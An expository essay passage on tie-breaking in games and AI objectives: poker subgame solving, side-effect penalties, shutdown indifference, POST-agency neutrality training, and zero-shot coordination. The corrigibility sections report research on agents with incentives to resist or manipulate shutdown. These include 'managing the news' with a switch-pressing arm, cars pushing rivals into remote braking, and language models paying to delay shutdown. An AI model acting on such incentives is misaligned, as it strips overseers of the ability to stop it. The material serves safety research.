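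Farina and Sandholm tested their one-sided refinement on larger games. They ran CFR for 10,000 iterations and used strategies from different points in the run as opponents, ranging from poor to nearly perfect. They compared the refined strategy's winnings against these opponents with those of unrefined equilibria from two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX.

The refined strategy usually won more, by at most around 1% of the game's value in Goofspiel and by up to several times the value in the Libratus endgame. These ratios are hard to compare across games, because a value close to zero makes any gain look large. CPLEX's solution for the endgame also appears to have been affected by numerical errors.

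In liar's dice, an unrefined strategy sometimes did better than the refined one against the stronger opponents. A solver that doesn't use refinements can still happen to break ties in a way that suits a particular opponent. Farina and Sandholm call their comparison a first "smoke test" and say that proving an advantage against people would take experiments with human players.

### Ties that cost something even against a perfect opponent

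Tie-breaking matters more when a program solves a game in pieces. Programs for large games often compute a rough strategy for the whole game, the *blueprint*, and then solve the rest of the game more precisely during play. When there is hidden information, the program can't safely assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. It therefore solves a *gadget game*, which adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the rest of the game.

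In the *resolving* gadget game, the opponent can play on or take a fixed payoff equal to the most they could have won from that point against the blueprint. If the opponent can never get more than this payoff by playing on against the new strategy, that strategy is at least as safe as the blueprint.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies to show that this leaves too many ties. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Player 1 should never forfeit and should guess heads and tails equally often, which earns 1/2 on average. Suppose the blueprint instead forfeits half the time and guesses heads the other half. It then earns 0 if Player 2 chose heads and −1/2 if tails.

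Let $f$, $h$ and $t$ be the new probabilities of forfeiting, guessing heads and guessing tails. Player 1 then earns $h - f$ against heads and $t - f$ against tails. In the gadget game, Player 2 plays on only when this is worse for Player 1 than the blueprint was, so Player 1's total is

$$\min(0,\; h-f) + \min\!\left(-\tfrac12,\; t-f\right).$$

The highest possible total is −1/2, and every strategy with $h \ge f$ and $t \ge f - \tfrac12$ achieves it. The blueprint itself qualifies, forfeits included. In the full game, however, the tied strategies differ in their *exploitability*, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game:

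| Player 1's strategy | Against heads | Against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit half the time, otherwise heads | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Always guess heads | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Guess heads three quarters of the time | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Guess evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the earlier examples, a foolish plan lowered a player's payoff only after the opponent made a mistake, but here it does so even if the opponent makes none. In the gadget game, Player 2 can take the fixed payoff, so Player 1's decision is off-path. The real game has no fixed payoff, so Player 1 has to make this decision every time.

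Kubíček and colleagues therefore make the opponent play on with a small probability, in proportions called the *prior*. They call the limit a *gadget game sequential equilibrium*. It needs trembles only at the entrance to the remaining game, and in the linear program they affect only the objective. If the prior gives heads and tails the weights $p_H$ and $p_T$, Player 1 now chooses among the tied strategies by maximising

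$$p_H\,(h-f) + p_T\,(t-f).$$

Forfeiting lowers both terms, so $f$ must be zero, but the refinement doesn't determine how to guess. With equal weights, every split between heads and tails still ties. If $p_H is slightly larger, Player 1 always guesses heads, which has an exploitability of 1/2. That is half the blueprint's, but still more exploitable than guessing heads and tails equally often.

An older alternative, the *max-margin* gadget game, maximises the smallest improvement on the blueprint. In this example it guesses heads three quarters of the time, which improves on the blueprint by 3/4 in both cases. This is better than always guessing heads, but the blueprint's errors still bias the strategy. Player 1 guesses tails less often only because the blueprint did so badly against tails.

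Kubíček and colleagues prove that for any solution of a gadget game, some refined solution does at least as well in each of the opponent's possible situations. So the refinement never has to exclude the best solution, but finding it may require the right prior. For the prior, they suggest using how often the blueprint's own opponent would reach each situation.

They tested this on five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a small version of liar's dice, using 45 blueprints for each game, 25 from various stages of CFR training and 20 random. The refinement never made the combined strategy more exploitable and often made it less so, sometimes by more than half. The gains were larger in the resolving gadget game than in the max-margin one. In Leduc poker, the refined resolving version also beat the max-margin version, which researchers had generally regarded as the better method.

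These results are stronger evidence than winnings against a few chosen opponents, because exploitability measures how a strategy does against the opponent best able to beat it. But the games were small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and Kubíček and colleagues leave full-size poker for future work.

They also let the methods play one another in larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, using neural networks to estimate the value of positions beyond one move ahead. Simply assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint worked well in Goofspiel but poorly in liar's dice, while the max-margin method worked well in liar's dice but poorly in Goofspiel. The resolving method with the blueprint as its prior worked well in both.

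No prior helps if the safety requirement rules out every good strategy. Kubíček and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 2 chooses first, in secret, and Player 1's blueprint is to always play rock. The blueprint always beats scissors, so a new strategy must also always play rock to do at least as well against scissors. Always playing rock is therefore the only solution of either gadget game, and Player 2 can beat it every time with paper.

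## Which ties can no assumption about mistakes break?

If the delivery robot can slip, the hall is better than the ledge, because slips lose parcels more often on the ledge and the reward counts parcels. Slips can't break the tie between the hall and the vase route in this way, because the reward has no term for vases. Allowing for mistakes makes the robot's plan matter in more situations, but the same reward applies in all of them.

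If the robot slips with probability $h$ at each decision in the hall and $v$ at each decision on the vase route, the hall route is worth $1-h^2$ and the vase route $1-v^2$. As before, unequal slip rates break the tie, and swapping them would reverse the preference by the same margin. The vase's value appears in neither expression, so changing it would not affect the choice.

More elaborate assumptions about mistakes don't help. Properness makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose, but breaking a vase loses the robot no reward, so a mistake that breaks one is no rarer than the same mistake in an empty corridor. Ranked beliefs add unlikely events for the robot to consider, but the reward still doesn't depend on what happens to the vase in any of them.

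The argument assumes that the omitted feature does not affect anything in the objective. If broken glass punctured a tyre on one trip in a thousand, the vase route would result in fewer deliveries on average, and ordinary maximisation would rule it out.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) say that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because side effects disturb a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want. If so, choosing arbitrarily among tied policies would do more harm than good on average. A robot with one harmless route and ten that each break something would do damage on an average of ten trips in eleven if it chose at random.

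### When the harm helps a little

In Amodei and colleagues' own example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, so knocking it over and avoiding it aren't tied. They warn that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". If the vase route saved the delivery robot time worth 0.001 of a parcel, it would be the only optimal route, and a tie-breaking rule would have no effect.

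Russell (2014) claims more broadly, in *Of myths and moonshine*, that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this isn't obviously true. Extreme values are likely if the system pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but this is less clear if ordinary values are good enough.

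Suppose the robot has an hour of battery to divide between hauling parcels and steering carefully around people's belongings. If every extra minute of hauling earns more reward, the best plan leaves no time for care. If there are only 40 minutes of hauling to do, any plan that includes all 40 earns the maximum reward, with anything from 0 to 20 minutes of care. A tie-breaker can help only in this second case, by selecting the full 20 minutes. The objective doesn't favor either extreme there, but a solver that returns corner solutions, like the simplex method, would still pick 0 or 20.

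In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the first case. In their model, people care about a list of attributes, the objective mentions only some of them, and the attributes compete for limited resources. If the objective increases whenever any attribute it mentions increases, and optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

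*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model and finds conditions under which even an objective that covers everything people care about can be catastrophic. In its one-dimensional example, the state with the highest value under the objective is the worst one for people. An agent that optimises weakly spreads its probability over many states, but concentrates it on the worst state as optimisation strengthens. The objective in this example ranks the states wrongly, so there is no tie to break.

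### Supplying the missing value

To choose the hall for the right reason, the robot needs information that the delivery reward doesn't contain. A designer who thinks of vases can add a penalty for breaking them. Any positive penalty breaks a true tie, but if the vase route saves 0.001, the penalty has to be larger than that. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer may not be able to list everything a robot could damage, so they discuss ways to penalise side effects in general. They report no experiments, but they anticipate several failures.

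The simplest idea is to penalise a robot for any difference between the present state of the world and the starting state. The robot would then resist changes that other people make, such as moving a chair. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" can be hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The choice of how to measure difference also matters, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change.

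Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. One measure of influence is *empowerment*, the amount of information that the agent's choice of actions can transmit to the future state of the world. If the effect of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes has two outcomes, or one bit. If a bystander writes down ten of the robot's moves, each in one of four directions, there are $4^{10}$ possible notes, or 20 bits. The penalty is therefore far larger for the notes than for the power cut. It can even reward breaking the vase, because the robot then loses the option to break it later.

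If the robot breaks ties by preserving future options, it spares the vase. From the hall, it can still reach a future where the vase is intact or one where it is broken, while the vase route leaves only a future where it is broken. Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed this idea in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), where they penalise an agent for making states harder to reach than under some baseline.

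Two choices of baseline created bad incentives in small grid environments. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent could stop a person from eating sushi, because eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both incentives.

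*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, 2020) tested a related penalty in a more complex game. The penalty applied to changes in the agent's ability to pursue a randomly generated secondary reward. The agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects that nobody had listed.

These methods give the robot a general preference for leaving things as they are or keeping options open. That is a reasonable guess about vases, but it can be wrong in other cases. Someone may want the robot to tear down a wall, and locking a person in a room for an hour is a serious harm even though the robot can later unlock the door.

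### Designed indifference to an off switch

Sometimes a designer creates a tie on purpose. An agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and an agent that values being switched off has a reason to cause it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a way to remove both incentives by making the agent indifferent to whether someone presses the shutdown switch.

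Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal objective and $U_S$ an objective that rewards shutting down safely. If nobody presses the switch after the agent's first action $a$, the agent receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S + f(a)$, with the correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a].$$

Call the first term on the right $v(a)$. The correction makes the agent's expected value equal to $v(a)$ whether or not anyone presses the switch. If the probability of a press is $q$, the total is

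$$(1-q)\,v(a) + q\,v(a) = v(a).$$

The agent won't give up anything to change $q$, and it shuts down when someone presses the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the stop signal reaches the delivery robot in the hall but not on the vase route. Both routes have $v(a) = 1$, so they tie for every $q$. Assuming that someone occasionally presses the switch by accident doesn't break the tie, because the correction cancels the consequences of a press however often it happens.

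If the vase route saves a billionth of a parcel, the robot takes it and loses the signal. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent prefers any gain on $U_N$, however small, to any improvement in how safely it would shut down, however large. Their example is an agent that writes software for construction machinery and won't spend the slightest effort on making the machines obey a stop command.

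The correction also encourages what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch then stays unpressed only after heads, so $v(a)$ rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

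Later work found related weaknesses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simpler correction, which gives the agent what it would expect to receive once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. An agent with this correction may still prefer to avoid reaching that point. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can ensure obedience, but only under certain assumptions. One is that the agent remains able to obey regardless of its earlier actions, an ability that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect.

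An agent that is indifferent to its own shutdown isn't necessarily indifferent to the shutdown of others. *Indifference*, an online post by Stuart Armstrong that develops a formalism with Henrik Åslund, describes two self-driving cars training for a race on an icy track. When a car skids, a controller brakes it remotely and corrects its reward so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to force the other onto the ice, because a braked rival is easier to beat.

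If each car starts with an even chance of winning a prize of 1, forcing a rival to brake raises a car's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The post proposes correcting both cars' rewards whenever either is braked, here by adding 0.5 to the braked car's reward and subtracting 0.5 from the other's. The designer has to build in this correction, and needs to know how each car would behave and what its expected reward would be.

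### A gap that a small bonus doesn't close

Indifference is also fragile. If staying on and shutting down are each worth 10 to an agent, and it then finds a way to get 10.01 by staying on, it has a reason to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues' correction has to adjust for every such change.

A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one is slightly improved. Suppose you can't choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. If you were indifferent, an extra euro a year in Rome would make you prefer Rome. If you have a preferential gap, you still can't choose, even though you prefer the Rome job with the extra euro to the one without it. You can't represent these preferences by giving each job a number, because Paris would need the same number as both Rome jobs, while the better-paid Rome job would need a higher number than the other.

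*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with gaps of this kind. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The agent ranks possible courses of events that end in shutdown at the same time, but has no preference between any two that end at different times. Thornley uses "preference" to mean only that the agent reliably chooses one option over the other, so an agent that sometimes chooses each has no preference between them.

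An agent rarely knows when it will be shut down, so it has to choose between lotteries over different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies *neutrality*: the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability from one length to another. If one option is better for some possible length and at least as good for all the others, the agent takes it, even if the other option makes a longer and more productive run more likely. An agent without this property would be like someone who is happy to decide by coin toss but pays to bias the coin.

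Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train such agents. An agent repeats the same task many times and cannot tell the repetitions apart. In repetition $i$, a coin worth $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of earlier repetitions with the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets a factor of about 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one. Since the agent can't keep count, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can at that length.

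The researchers first tested this on simple agents in small grids. In the main example, the task ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a fixed choice. Ordinary agents scored 0.199, roughly what an agent would get by choosing the shorter run 3% of the time. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.995 and collected 90.0% of the coins available at their chosen lengths, compared with 93.6% for ordinary agents.

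Another experiment tested how a bonus affects the agent's choice between lengths. It left out the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agent never chose one length more than about 89% of the time. An ordinary agent would switch from one length to the other as the coin's value passed 1. The trained lack of preference is therefore much less sensitive to a bonus than indifference is, but the choice probabilities still depend on the coin's value. Under POST, no bonus, however large, creates a preference between lengths. Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ to keep the agent neutral over a wider range of values.

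Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) and tested the agents on tasks they hadn't trained on. Trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, the new agents collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen lengths, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better in training, so the new agents' randomness may have prevented overfitting. Neutrality reached about 0.75 for PPO and 0.77 for A2C.

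Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. The researchers then asked the models about something they hadn't trained for, which was whether to pay to influence the time of shutdown. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech:

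| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the odds alone** | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| **Pay to change them** | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

Paying raises the expected score but lowers the score for each time of shutdown, so a neutral agent should refuse. According to the authors' post on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training had these effects on 500 such prompts:

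| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the models had never trained on choices between lotteries. But a neutral agent would never pay, and when the models sample their answers, Qwen would still pay about 30% of the time and Llama about 23%. In a control test, Llama was also reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score at both lengths, so some of its change may be a general aversion to that option. Qwen behaved more as intended. Neither test involved an agent that could prevent its own shutdown.

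Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality about length can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields $n$. An agent that chooses each half the time averages $(n+1)/2$ coins, which is $(n-1)/2$ fewer than if it always chose the long run. This loss grows without limit as $n$ increases. The measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in realistic settings, where every option leaves some chance of each length. Cullen and colleagues leave testing this experimentally to future work.

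Thorstad also questions the theorems that make shutdown look difficult. One of Thornley's earlier results assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself, which makes tampering another omitted feature. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and evading a request to shut down. It would also learn from the request that carrying on might be dangerous. This is a good objection if the agent's values include those wishes, but Thornley's proposal is meant as protection in case they don't.

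Another objection is that agents with gaps in their preferences can make trades that leave them worse off. Someone with the better-paid Rome job might swap it for Paris, then swap Paris for the Rome job that pays a euro less, without ever acting against a preference. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent can avoid this by considering whole plans and never picking one that is worse than another available plan. It could accept either the better-paid Rome job or Paris, but not a sequence of swaps that ends in the worse-paid Rome job.

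Neutrality leaves one of Soares and colleagues' problems unsolved. An agent that never gives anything up to change when it will be shut down also won't give anything up to repair a broken off switch, if the repair affects only the time of shutdown.

### Two conventions that work equally well

Some ties remain even when the objective includes everything that matters. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two open doors, and each earns 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise.

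| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a robot's partner intends to go left but slips to the right with probability ε, going left earns 1 − ε and going right earns ε, so left is better for every ε below one half. By the same calculation, right is better if the partner intends to go right. Meeting on the left and meeting on the right are both strict equilibria, so perfection, properness and the other refinements rule out neither. In a third equilibrium, each robot tosses a coin and they meet half the time. This equilibrium is also perfect and proper, because it already gives every action positive probability. Following the logit equilibria from random play doesn't break the tie either, since by symmetry an even split remains an equilibrium at every level of precision.

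When one program trains both robots together, this does no harm, because they settle on a door during training. A robot runs into trouble when it is paired with one from a separate training run that settled on the other door.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both earn its value, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who train together learn to pull the same one of the nine. If one of them is then paired with someone who trained separately, the two match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average.

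Other-play trains each agent as if its partner's copy of the game might have been relabelled in any way that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. The nine equal levers are interchangeable, so choosing one of them earns 1/9 on average. No such relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, so choosing it earns 0.9, and other-play selects it. Both players give up a tenth of a point to use the only lever they can identify independently. Other-play therefore does more than break ties, because it rules out coordinating on a lever worth 1, which every refinement based on vanishing mistakes would still allow.

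Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. Agents trained with other-play scored higher than agents trained in the usual way when paired with separately trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

To break a tie, other-play needs a difference between the options that relabelling can't remove. With two identical doors and a single trip, each robot must choose each door half the time under any method that treats the doors alike, so the robots meet half the time. If they meet on the first of two trips, they can meet again by both returning to the same door or by both switching to the other. These rules work equally well, and neither depends on which door is called "left". Other-play therefore leaves them tied, and a robot that returns will miss a partner that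 switches.

Johannes Treutlein, Michael Dennis and colleagues identified this problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). They added a tie-breaking step to other-play and proved that the result is optimal for their formal version of zero-shot coordination. But they didn't regard this as a solution, because agents that share an arbitrary tie-breaking rule have in effect agreed on a convention beforehand, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out.

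In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), each agent chooses its actions as if all earlier moves came from a fixed policy, such as random play, and all future moves will come from the policy it is learning. A hint in Hanabi then conveys only its literal information about the cards, not a private code developed in training. The method leads to a unique policy, so separate training runs can agree. When the fixed policy is random play, this is close to an assumption about mistakes, but it assumes far more randomness than a vanishing tremble does. The method still can't determine which of two identical doors two robots should use on their first trip.

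People often solve such problems with information from outside the payoffs. Most would probably return to the door where they met last time, because repeating a choice seems more natural than switching. A designer can give robots the same habit, or publish a rule to use the left-hand door, which works only if the other designers adopt it too.

### When one player's tie matters to another

An agent's choice between actions that are equally good for it can determine someone else's payoff. Megiddo (2023) gives an example in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*. Player 1 first decides whether Player 2 earns 1 or 0. After seeing this choice, Player 2 decides whether Player 1 earns 1 or 0. Neither player's move directly affects their own payoff.

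Player 2 has four plans, which are to help always, never, only if Player 1 helped, or only if Player 1 didn't. Whatever Player 1 does, by choice or by mistake, all four earn Player 2 the same. No assumption about Player 1's mistakes can therefore rule any of them out. But Player 1's best move depends on the plan:

| Player 2's plan | Player 1 earns by helping | Player 1 earns by not helping |
|---|---|---|
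| Always help | 1 | 1 |
| Never help | 0 | 0 |
| Help only if helped | 1 | 0 |
| Help only if not helped | 0 | 1 |

Adding a tiny random bonus to Player 2's payoffs would break the tie, but it could select any of the four plans. A change of a billionth in Player 2's payoff could lower Player 1's payoff by a point. It could also lower Player 2's own payoff by a point, if the selected plan gave Player 1 a reason not to help. Megiddo concludes that small perturbations are not a reasonable way to break such ties.

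Megiddo suggests using the *other* player's payoff as a secondary criterion. When Player 2 helps only if Player 1 has helped, Player 1's only sensible choice is to help, and both earn 1. Always helping is less effective, because Player 1 then earns 1 either way and has no reason to help. Player 2 loses nothing by following the conditional plan, but it punishes Player 1 even for failing to help by mistake.

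Megiddo considers it acceptable for a lone player to break ties arbitrarily or at random. The vase probably has an owner, though, so the delivery robot may not be a lone player. The robot earns 1 on either route, but the owner loses the vase on one of them and might then ban the robot from the building. The robot can break the tie in the owner's favour by taking the hall, but only if someone has told it what the owner wants.
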